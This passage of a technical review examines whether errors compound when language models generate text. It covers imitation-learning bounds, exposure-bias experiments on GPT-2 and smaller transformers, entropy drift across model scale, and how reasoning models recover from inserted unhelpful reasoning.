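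He and colleagues also doubt that an imperfect fit causes severe exposure bias. They invented a tiny language in which every text has two tokens, each equally likely to be A or B, and a model that starts with A 90 percent of the time. The model's predictions are perfect after B, but its probabilities are off by 0.4 after A. Its average error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on real prefixes and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on its own, which is severe exposure bias. But maximum-likelihood training would be unlikely to produce this model. If it predicts better after B, its training data probably contained more texts that begin with B, and then it should start with B too often, not A.

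This argument is reasonable for prefixes that the data contain, but it doesn't cover a planted token. Even a model with a perfect fit could do anything after *copper*, because it would never generate *copper* there and the divergence would stay at zero. A random-token test therefore examines behavior that neither a low loss nor the absence of exposure bias guarantees.

### A chain of 1,024 tokens

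Cundy and Ermon use a toy chain to show that a small divergence guarantees little about generated text. At each step, the model gives a total probability of ε to tokens that no real text would have there, and otherwise predicts perfectly. The real tokens share the remaining 1 − ε, so each step adds −log(1 − ε) to the divergence, which for small ε is very close to ε itself.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 small's limit, the total divergence is about 1.02 nats. Per token this is tiny, and the model's perplexity is only 0.1 percent above the lowest possible value. Yet the chance of generating all 1,024 tokens without an error is 0.999 to the power of 1,024, or about 36 percent. (Cundy and Ermon's text gives 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ for this chance. That is actually the chance of at least one error, here 64 percent. The slip does not affect their argument.)

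The divergence is also the same whatever the model does after an error. A text of 1,024 tokens contains about one wrong token on average if the model recovers at the next token, and about 384 if it never recovers and every token after the first error counts as wrong. Other divergences penalise off-distribution text, and Cundy and Ermon train their method with one of them.

### The parallel with imitation learning

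Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records what the expert did in each situation and trains the program to predict it. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is a case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the expert is whatever process produced the text.

This method's weakness shows when a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of steering back from the verge. A small mistake takes the program somewhere the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

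Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Their bound applies to a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a learner whose average error rate is ε in the situations that the expert meets. The learner's first error has a probability of about ε at each step and can spoil at most T steps, so the extra cost over all T steps is at most T × ε × T, or T²ε. This is a worst-case bound, which holds however the learner behaves after a mistake, even if it never recovers.

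Some learners come close to this growth rate. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example from 2006, and a simple copying task gives the same formula. In this task, every correct token is 0, and the learner copies the previous token but flips it between 0 and 1 with probability ε. When the previous token is correct, the learner is wrong at rate ε. When it continues its own output, one flip makes every later token wrong until a second flip undoes it. With ε = 0.001 and 100 tokens, the expected number of wrong tokens is 4.7 when the learner continues its own output, compared with 0.1 when every previous token is correct.

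The toy chain grows in a similar way. These are the expected numbers of wrong tokens at the same error rate:

| Length | If the model recovers at once | If it never recovers | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 384 | 1,049 |

Doubling the length from 100 to 200 tokens doubles the damage for a model that recovers and nearly quadruples it for one that doesn't. At 1,024 tokens, the bound exceeds the length of the text, so it no longer rules anything out.

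Ross and colleagues' remedy is the algorithm DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's recordings and then performs the task itself. The expert gives the correct action for every situation the learner encountered, including those that followed a mistake. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a learner has error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only linearly with T if u stays small. u is small if the expert can repair a mistake within a few steps. If even the expert cannot repair it, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

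For text, u is probably small, because a competent writer who had to continue "leaves every morning at copper" could return to the subject of the ferry in a few words. But the corrections are hard to get, because someone has to supply good next tokens for the model's own flawed prefixes, and a collection of web pages does not contain them.

Arora and colleagues apply the bounds to language models and place the total error between Tε, if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε. The upper limit isn't guaranteed, because they measure the error at each step as a divergence, which has no maximum, whereas Ross and Bagnell's proof requires a loss of at most 1 per step. A model that is extremely confident and wrong after a strange prefix could exceed T²ε. The bounds also don't show where real models fall between the two limits. Arora and colleagues measured nearly quadratic growth in GPT-2, while He and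 colleagues found hardly any growth in their own models.

### If the model can fit the data

The quadratic bound starts from an error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning has a much better guarantee when it uses the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use. They assume that some setting of the model's weights matches the expert exactly, and that the model uses the same weights at every step, as transformers do. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the extra cost is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

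8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the highest possible cost of a whole sequence, N is the number of candidate models and n is the number of training sequences. The length enters only through R. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T and the growth is linear.

The proof holds even if the learner never recovers from an error. It depends only on whether the learner and the expert ever choose differently in a sequence, and it counts any difference as the full penalty R. The two produce the same sequence until they first differ, so the chance of a difference is the same whether one runs the learner or the expert. Low loss on the expert's sequences therefore limits how often the learner's own sequences go wrong. In the toy chain, ε would have to shrink as the texts get longer. To generate 90 percent of 1,024-token texts without an error, the model would need an ε of about 0.0001. Longer training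 texts also contain more tokens to learn from, which makes such a small ε easier to reach.

Real text rarely has a single correct next token, and the guarantee is weaker when the expert may choose different tokens in the same context. If the whole text gets one quality score from 0 to 1, the guarantee still doesn't depend on the text's length. If every token can add a penalty, keeping the total below a fixed limit can require a number of training texts that grows with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that this requirement also applies to learners that can consult the expert, so DAgger's corrections don't avoid it in general.

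All of these guarantees apply to text that the model generates by itself, and they limit how often it makes an error. In a random-token test, the researcher inserts the error, so a model could satisfy every guarantee and still fail the test every time.

Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not noticeably increase the learner's shortfall in a walking simulation or an Atari game. The shortfall did increase with length when small transformers learned to close open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this increase to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex network. Their evidence is that the expert network's weights, by one measure of their size, also grew with length.

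### If it cannot

No language model can exactly represent the distribution of all text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the dependence on length returns when models cannot fit the data. Maximum-likelihood training can then pick a much worse model even though a good one is available, and the gap between them can grow by a factor that increases with the length of the text.

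In an invented example, 999 of every 1,000 texts consist of the letter *a* repeated 1,024 times, and one consists of *b* repeated 1,024 times. The model is too simple to use the prefix, so it must give *a* the same probability at every position. A probability of almost 1 is best for generating text, because it gives the right kind of text 99.9 percent of the time. But the rare *b* text is then so improbable that its loss is enormous. Maximum-likelihood training therefore settles on 0.999, the share of *a* in the data. With that setting, only 36 percent of the generated texts consist entirely of *a*, and nearly all the others mix the two letters, which no real text does.

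Rohatgi and colleagues measure the gap between P and M with the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√P − √M)², which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap. In the example, it is 0.001 for the best model and 0.80 for the one that training picks.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a better training method could avoid this in principle. The data contain enough information, and a known statistical method can extract it, but that method requires an impractical amount of computation. Changing the loss at each token helps only up to a point, because in the worst case any objective that adds up losses token by token leaves a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length. They call this limit the next-token prediction barrier. For one simple class of models, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, under a standard cryptographic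 assumption.

These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real text comes to them. But they suggest the problem should be worse for small models such as GPT-2, which fit the data less well.

### Must errors grow exponentially?

Yann LeCun made a much stronger claim in *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard. He argued that if each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. On his slide, he called language models that generate one token after another "doomed" and said the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign. PPC Land reported that he repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025.

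The formula is the same as the one for an error-free text in the toy chain. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) that LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption.

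The argument has weaker points than its assumption that errors are independent. By the chain rule, even if errors are not independent, the chance of no error in n tokens is the product (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eᵢ is the chance of an error at token i if there has been none before it. This product shrinks exponentially as long as the error rates stay above some fixed positive level. The argument fails if the rates fall towards zero fast enough as the text goes on, or if a text can contain an error and still end up correct.

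Recovery makes a large difference. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, in which the text can return to the track after leaving it. Suppose it leaves with probability 0.001 at each token and returns with probability 0.1. Late in a long text, it is then on track about 99 percent of the time. Without recovery, the probability of being on track is 36 percent after 1,024 tokens and keeps falling towards zero. In both cases, the chance that the text contains no error *anywhere* still shrinks exponentially. That chance matters for a long number, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong, but mostly not for a news report or a worked solution that can include "wait, that's wrong". For such texts, LeCun's e should be the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs, which may be far lower than the rate of all mistakes.

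*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead questions the assumption that the error rate is constant. It argues that only key tokens, such as factual claims and changes of topic, carry a serious risk of error, and that the risk at all other tokens falls towards zero as the text gets longer. It cites a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens depend strongly on distant parts of the text. If the error rate were 1 percent at those tokens and zero elsewhere, a text of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 0.004 percent if the rate were 1 percent at every token.

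That is a big improvement, but the decay is still exponential if the share of key tokens stays at 9 percent. At 10,000 tokens, the chance would be down to about 0.01 percent. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but they did not fit their model to data.

Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can also raise the predicted failure rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which every earlier error raises the chance of the next. The failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate with a clean prefix and c is the effect of earlier errors. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the rate is 0.3 percent at step 100 and 14 percent at step 500. This model is closer to the idea of one wrong token spoiling the rest than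 LeCun's formula, in which errors don't cause further errors. But the equation is only a rough illustration, and nobody has estimated c for a real language model.

Even where LeCun's assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on task length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks minor therefore makes the task ten times as long. The paper also found that real models' accuracy per step does not stay constant.

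*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts from eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right. The exponential formula fitted the results poorly, even though this scoring should suit LeCun's argument by making any wrong token fatal. Accuracy stayed close to 100 percent for short tasks, then fell as a power of the length, which is slower than exponential decay in the long run. For example, if accuracy has dropped to 10 percent and falls in inverse proportion to the square of the length, doubling the length reduces it to 2.5 percent, whereas exponential decay would reduce it to 1 percent.

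Raju and Netrapalli's own formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one, and it has two adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential formula. They attribute the errors to small inaccuracies in the network's attention mechanism, which selects the parts of the prefix that matter for the next token. Over a long input, these inaccuracies add up until the model predicts a wrong token. On this account, the model fails because the task is long, even without an early mistake. The results count against exponential decay, but they don't show what the same models would do after a token that someone else inserted.

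## Do models recover, or do the errors grow?

Both can happen. In tests, small language models went back to writing normal sentences after a badly damaged prefix. But base models' text drifts away from real text over hundreds of tokens, even without an inserted error. A reasoning model can write fluently after an inserted passage and still answer the wrong question.

### Switching the prefix

If a model's own mistakes spoil the text after them, the model should write better after a real prefix than after one it wrote itself. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), using the transformer they had trained on Wikipedia articles. Each prefix was 120 tokens long and was either a real passage, a real opening of 20 tokens followed by 100 tokens of the model's own text, a shuffled passage, or random words.

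One article was about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam. After the real prefix, the model wrote that Headlam was promoted to squadron leader. After its own prefix, it wrote about a chief flying instructor at "Moth City" who flew Japanese Zero fighters. The facts are doubtful, but the two texts are about equally fluent. The shuffled prefix ended in "( Air Marshal against West April July", and the model closed the bracket, then described a wing commander who replaced Headlam in October 1942. After the random prefix, it wrote about a politician who died of "mild cancer of the left foot".

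He and colleagues call this ability self-recovery. To measure it, they defined two ratios. EB-M scores the next 20 tokens that the model generates:

EB-M = score after real prefixes / score after the model's own prefixes

The main score was BLEU, which measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts, here 10,000 real passages. With 60-token prefixes, the model scored 0.376 after real text, 0.375 after its own text and 0.342 after shuffled text. Dividing the real-text score by each of the others gives a ratio of almost exactly 1 for the model's own text and 1.10 for shuffled text.

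EB-C compares the model's probabilities for the very next token with the true ones:

EB-C = average distance from the true probabilities after the model's own prefixes / the same distance after real prefixes

This time the distance for real prefixes is in the denominator, because a larger distance is worse. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint. Nobody knows the true probabilities for Wikipedia text, so He and colleagues used a 16-layer network's probabilities in their place and trained a 4-layer network on text the larger one generated.

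In the final version of the paper, published in 2021, He and colleagues report these ratios for prefixes of up to 100 tokens:

| Prefix length | EB-M, own text | EB-M, shuffled text | EB-C, own text | EB-C, shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.998 | 1.059 | 1.019 | 1.885 |
| 40 | 1.003 | 1.082 | 1.013 | 1.869 |
| 60 | 1.001 | 1.102 | 1.011 | 1.886 |
| 100 | 1.003 | 1.112 | 1.009 | 1.926 |

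The model's own mistakes did little harm to the text that followed. The highest EB-C ratio for its own text was 1.027, at 30 tokens, and the ratio did not grow with the length of the prefix. EB-M did rise slightly on backward-BLEU, which measures diversity, from 1.002 at 20 tokens to 1.010 at 100. That rise is probably real, since each figure averages ten runs.

Artificial damage had a larger effect. Shuffling the prefix raised EB-M by 6 to 11 percent, and replacing 30 percent of its tokens with random ones had an effect of about 10 percent. About three in ten prefixes in the second experiment must have ended in a random token, so it partly tests the effect of a random final token, but those prefixes were also damaged in many other places.

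On EB-C, shuffling nearly doubled the distance from the true probabilities. He et al. suspect that EB-C shows a larger effect because it measures a single token, which gives the model no time to recover. To check whether the damage fades, they had the model write an unscored stretch of text after a shuffled or partly random prefix, then scored only the text that followed. Both ratios fell as the unscored stretch got longer, in every setting they tried.

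### What the two ratios leave out

A falling EB-M shows that the text is becoming more like Wikipedia text in general, but not that it has returned to its subject. He et al. point out that a model that ignores the prefix and picks words by their frequency would easily pass their test.

EB-C depends on the prefix, but the "true" probabilities come from another neural network, which was trained on no more shuffled text than the model under test. If both networks make the same errors after a shuffled prefix, those errors are counted as agreement. The value of 1.9 could therefore be too low or too high.

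Neither ratio measures overall quality. ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing, mostly had an EB-C below 1, so it handled its own prefixes better than real ones. Its developers acknowledge that it still generates worse text than a model trained by maximum likelihood.

Human ratings fill part of this gap. He and colleagues had crowd workers rate 250 continuations in each condition from 0 to 5, with five ratings per continuation. The workers judged the quality of each continuation before they saw the prefix, and then judged how well the two fitted together:

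| Prefix length | Quality after real text | Quality after own text | Fit after real text | Fit after own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The loss was about 1 percent for quality and 3 percent for fit, again with no clear growth. Some of the loss in fit may be due to the prefix, since a muddled passage is hard to continue well. The workers did not rate continuations of shuffled or random prefixes, so the evidence for recovery from heavy damage comes only from the automatic scores and a few samples.

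He and colleagues also tried a German–English translation model, forcing it to begin each translation with three random tokens. A sentence about being a little afraid of technology became "kids - ds i got a little scared of technology". The model still had the intact German sentence to guide it, but it did not always recover. A sentence that means "I'm going to show you that now" became "told ct happening to you now".

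### Accumulated error in GPT-2

By contrast, Arora and colleagues concluded that errors accumulate and make the text worse. They gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue to a total of 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as a substitute for the true distribution of text.

At every token, they took the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference model's probabilities and GPT-2's. Let R be the sum of these divergences over the first l tokens of text that GPT-2 generates, and let ε be the average divergence per token on real text. Then

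accumulated error = R / ε

excess error = 100 × (R − lε) / lε

If GPT-2 predicted as well on its own text as on real text, R would be lε, the accumulated error would be l and the excess error would be zero. If instead the average divergence were 0.5 nats on real text and 0.6 nats on 100 tokens of generated text, R would be 60, the accumulated error would be 120 and the excess error would be 20 percent.

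The excess error depended heavily on the decoding method. Beam search keeps several candidate texts, here five, and returns the most probable. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, here 100, and top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together have a set probability, here 94 percent. The table also gives the share of 4-grams that repeat an earlier one, which is about 3 percent in the human text.

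| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated 4-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Top-k sampling | 35% | 17% |
| Top-p sampling | 49% | 22% |

(A caption elsewhere in the paper puts the figure for greedy decoding at over 70 percent.)

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the accumulated error as near-quadratic. This fits the shape of the curve, because the excess error rose almost in proportion to the length, but the accumulated error is still far below the quadratic bound from imitation learning. With an excess of 61 percent, it is about 824 over 512 tokens. It would be 512 if errors did not compound, and the bound is 512 squared, or 262,144.

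Perplexity is a poor measure of this growth. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the average error on real text, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on text that GPT-2 generated.

The decoding methods with more excess error mostly produced more repetition, which Arora and colleagues take as evidence that accumulated errors cause degeneration. But the decoding method could cause both the excess error and the repetition. Greedy decoding may produce repetition directly, and a repetitive prefix may then make the two networks' predictions differ more.

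The score is also a poor guide to overall quality. Sampling at temperature 1.2 scores best, even though a high temperature makes the model choose unsuitable tokens more often. Arora and colleagues judge the sample from this method the most coherent of those they print, but it has General Grant arrested at the "Battle of Camp Amish" and puts Fort Laramie in Mississippi. With greedy decoding, the model continued the same prompt by repeating a sentence about a broken blockade.

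### Why the two studies disagree

Translation aside, the studies ask nearly the same question, whether a model does worse on its own text than on real text, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformers trained on Wikipedia or on text from a Wikipedia model | GPT-2, without fine-tuning on Wikipedia |
| Longest text | 140 tokens | 512 tokens |
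| Decoding | Plain and top-k sampling | Six methods, including greedy decoding and beam search |
| What counts as an error | Low resemblance to Wikipedia text, or a different next-token distribution | A different next-token distribution |

Length explains part of the gap. If the excess error grows in proportion to length and reaches 39 percent after 512 tokens of plain sampling, it should be about 8 percent after 100. A problem that small would have been hard for He and colleagues to find with BLEU. But 8 percent is well above the 1 or 2 percent they found with EB-C, so the gap must have other causes too.

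One difference is that Arora and colleagues' average uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while EB-C uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and GPT-2 gives it 0.0001, that token alone adds about 4.3 nats to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats. A few very bad predictions can therefore raise Arora and colleagues' average a lot and hardly change EB-C.

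The difference in the models' training may matter even more. GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, while the reference model had been tuned to Wikipedia. If GPT-2 gradually turns an encyclopedia article into a good blog post, the reference model has to predict text less like what it was tuned on, and the divergence may grow even though a reader would find no mistake. He et al. avoided this problem by training the small network on text generated by the reference network.

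He and colleagues also did not try greedy decoding or beam search on Wikipedia text, and those methods gave the worst results for GPT-2. Their results are good evidence that a model trained on the right kind of text can sample about 100 tokens without much harm from its own mistakes. They don't rule out errors growing slowly over longer texts, or text degenerating rapidly under greedy decoding.

### Entropy drift

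Some of the best evidence that errors grow slowly comes from the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which can be computed without a reference model. Unlike the entropy of n-grams, it measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A model that had learned the distribution of real text perfectly would be as uncertain, on average, about its own text as about real text, so its entropy per token would match its loss on real text and stay roughly level as the text goes on.

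Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that this fails badly. They had four models continue real text by plain sampling and measured the entropy at the 700th word, averaged over more than 500 continuations. Converted to the same scale as perplexity, the results were:

| Model | Perplexity on real text | Uncertainty at word 700 of its own text |
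|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on a small news collection | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM trained on a large news collection | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer trained on the large news collection | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to a choice among 24 equally likely words in real text, and among 61 late in text it had generated. The figure for real text is approximate because Braverman and colleagues measured it on a few *New York Times* articles, as OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training or validation data.

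Entropy can be high without any error, because many words could legitimately come next at some points in a text. But real text doesn't become steadily less predictable, so a steady rise in entropy suggests that the model is moving into prefixes it can't continue well. The paper's samples support this. In one, a press release about a games company moves from one invented firm to another and mentions "the three previous Developers of MySQL".

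Greedy decoding tends to produce the opposite problem, text with too little entropy, which reads as repetitive rather than incoherent. Errors grow with length in both the GPT-2 study's greedy texts and Braverman and colleagues' samples, but the greedy texts have too little entropy and the samples too much.

### Does scale reduce the drift?

The drift mostly persists in models newer and larger than GPT-2, at least in base models. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured it in four families of models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model was given 128 tokens of a human-written text and generated up to 1,024 more. The texts were 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories from an online writing forum and 5,000 solutions to programming problems.

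In every family, the entropy rose as the text went on, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap between average entropy and average loss to a power of the model's size. For Wikipedia and stories, the exponent was about −0.05, so a model ten times as large would have a gap only 11 percent smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the gap.

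In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, larger models had a smaller gap on ordinary text. The exponent was about −0.13, so a tenfold increase in size reduced the gap by 26 percent. Size made almost no difference in the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer developers' choice of training data is responsible, but most of those developers have not published the details.

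To explain why scale helps so little, Cao and colleagues offer a simple model of derailment by a rare token. A program memorises m tokens drawn from a vocabulary in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. It then generates text by drawing from the tokens it has seen. If it ever draws one that it saw only once, it derails, and all later tokens come from a high-entropy distribution. The chance of derailing at each step is proportional to

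m^(1/α − 1)

When α is 1.5, as Cao and colleagues measured for code, ten times as much data cuts this chance by a little more than half. When α is 1, more data does not help, because a larger collection adds new rare tokens as fast as the old ones become familiar. Ordinary text is close to that case, with an α of 0.92 for Wikipedia and 1.11 for the stories.

The formula predicts exponents of 0.09 for Wikipedia, −0.10 for stories and −0.33 for code, which are fairly close to the measured values. But three datasets are a small sample, and the formula would fit equally well if the cause were rare concepts rather than rare tokens. Cao and colleagues think rare concepts are the better interpretation for real models.

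This is the nearest thing to a theory of the random-token test, but it makes the strong assumption that one unfamiliar token derails the text permanently. Results from He and colleagues suggest that this is too pessimistic, because their model returned to ordinary sentences even after 120 random words. A random-token test could check the assumption directly by putting common and rare tokens in the same prompts. If the theory is right, the rare tokens should raise the entropy more, and the rise should last.

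The upward drift also applies only to base models sampled at temperature 1. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and the largest tuned models ended up too certain instead of too uncertain. Their loss on human text also rose, which Cao and colleagues interpret as reduced diversity. The lower entropy helps explain how assistants can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. The base models' figures are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an assistant's text will deteriorate.

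### Wrong turns in a chain of thought

Reasoning models let us check separately whether a model detects an error, keeps writing fluent text, and reaches the right answer. These are hard to tell apart in a continuation of a news report. A model that does one of them may still fail at the others.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested noticing and answering separately. Their main subjects were five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from mathematics, science and programming tests. For each question, Yang and colleagues prepared four kinds of bad reasoning:

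- rambling with no content, such as "Let me break this down step by step" with no steps
- reasoning about an unrelated question, such as one on photosynthesis in place of a polynomial
- reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) instead of p(8)
- reasoning about the right question that contains mistakes and ends in a wrong answer

Yang and colleagues showed models the question and the reasoning together and asked whether the reasoning was useful. Most models did well on every kind of reasoning except mistaken solutions. The larger models were nearly perfect at spotting reasoning about an unrelated question.

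They then placed the same text at the start of the model's own chain of thought and let the model continue. Accuracy fell for all four kinds of text, in the worst case by 92 percent of its original level. The models often failed to recover from reasoning that they could easily identify as useless when asked. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the model was told what to look for in the noticing test but had to detect the problem unprompted in the recovery test.

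Yang and colleagues read 60 of the 70-billion-parameter model's attempts after a short piece of unrelated reasoning, 30 that succeeded and 30 that failed. In 28 of the failures, the model continued fluently with the wrong question. It checked its work at least once in 29 of the failures, but it checked details of the wrong problem and never whether it was working on the right one.

In 16 of the 30 successes, the model detected during its reasoning that it had the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when it wrote its final answer, after the chain of thought had ended. The other five were luck, such as a correct guess on a multiple-choice question. A test that scores only the answer would count all 30 as recoveries.

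Adding an instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again." to the end of the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a mistaken solution or a complete solution of the altered question, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. In the first two cases, accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

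Larger models were worse at recovering from unrelated passages cut to a tenth of their original length. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, the latter trained with reinforcement learning. Perhaps a larger model picks up more from a short passage about where it was heading, and so continues it more faithfully. When the inserted passage was complete, size made little difference.

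These results look much worse than those of von Recum and colleagues, whose reasoning models usually got back to the right answer after random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. This is probably partly because those models had their own earlier steps to return to, on problems they had already solved, while Yang and colleagues inserted the bad text before the model had done any work on the question.

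An encyclopedia paragraph in the middle of a calculation is obviously out of place, while a chain of thought about photosynthesis looks like the text a reasoning model normally produces. A passage that looks normal may therefore also do more damage than gibberish. That would fit the evidence on cliff tokens, which look harmless but can lead a solution to a wrong answer. If so, a random token like *copper* is a fairly easy test for a reasoning model, and *noon*, the plausible but wrong ending of the ferry prompt, might be harder.

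No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of text at the same position and length in the same models. Yang and colleagues could not include OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading reasoning models they name, because the developers did not give users access to the chain of thought. Their figures therefore come from openly available models of early 2025, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

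## Why can the text stay fluent but leave the subject?

The words likely to come next depend on the kind of document. After the word *John*, a news article is likely to continue with a verb, and a staff list with a surname and a job title. To predict both well, a model must respond to clues in the prefix about the kind of document, and a random token can be a misleading clue. On this account, text that drifts off topic stays fluent because it is normal text for the wrong kind of document.

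### An odd token as evidence

The account treats the next-token distribution as a weighted average over types of document:

p(next token | prefix) = Σ p(next token | type, prefix) × p(type | prefix)

Each new token changes the weights by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the weight of each type by the token's probability in that type, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the prefix so far gives a news article a weight of 0.999 and a staff list a weight of 0.001. At this point, *John* has a probability of 0.00001 in the article and 0.01 in the staff list. The products are 0.00000999 and 0.00001, so after *John* the two types are about equally likely. Other tokens would have other effects:

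| Token | Probability in a news article | Probability in a staff list | Weight of the staff list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *John* | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| A meaningless fragment | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.001 |
| *the* | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

The ratio between the two probabilities determines how much a token shifts the weights, and for *John* that ratio is 1,000. The fragment is much more surprising than *John*, but equally so in both documents, so it leaves the weights unchanged. If this account is right, a token plausible in another genre should do more harm than meaningless noise.

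The next few tokens can then determine which kind of document the text becomes. If the model picks a word that is ten times as likely in a staff list as in a news story, the weight of the staff list rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the words that follow will probably raise it further. A word typical of news would lower it. With a perfectly fitted model, about half of the continuations would become staff lists and half would return to the news, but each would read consistently as one or the other.

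A longer prompt should be harder to derail. Ten extra words that are each twice as likely in an article as in a staff list multiply the odds of an article by 1,024, enough to cancel the effect of *John*. An illustrative case study in *Position* (2026), an essay on machine-learning research, is consistent with this. Continuations from three older open models, including LLaMA 2, resembled their prompts more as the prompts grew from 10 to 200 tokens. Some of that increase could come from how resemblance was measured, because a ten-token prompt gives an embedding network little to compare.

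### The formal version

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical account of a related problem, how a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 predicts *Polish*. This prompt is unnatural because a biography would go on from the person's nationality to their occupation, not to another person.

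In this theory, every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs which words follow which. Each example in the prompt adds evidence for the right concept, and each unnatural join between examples adds a limited amount of error. If the evidence per example is larger than the error, the weight given to every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as examples are added.

A model can therefore stay on subject after an odd transition if enough ordinary text surrounds it. But the proof does not cover the random-token test. It assumes that the separator between examples is not much more likely under one concept than under another, an assumption that fails for *John*. It also assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that hidden Markov models, which are much simpler than real writers, generated the documents. The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many examples,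 whereas a random final token has no text after it to offset its effect.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text with five concepts. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 16-layer transformer gave the right answer 85 percent of the time. When the prompts came from concepts absent from the training data, a smaller transformer failed to learn from the examples. A random token may likewise create a prefix that fits no type of document in the training data, and in that case their account gives no clear prediction.

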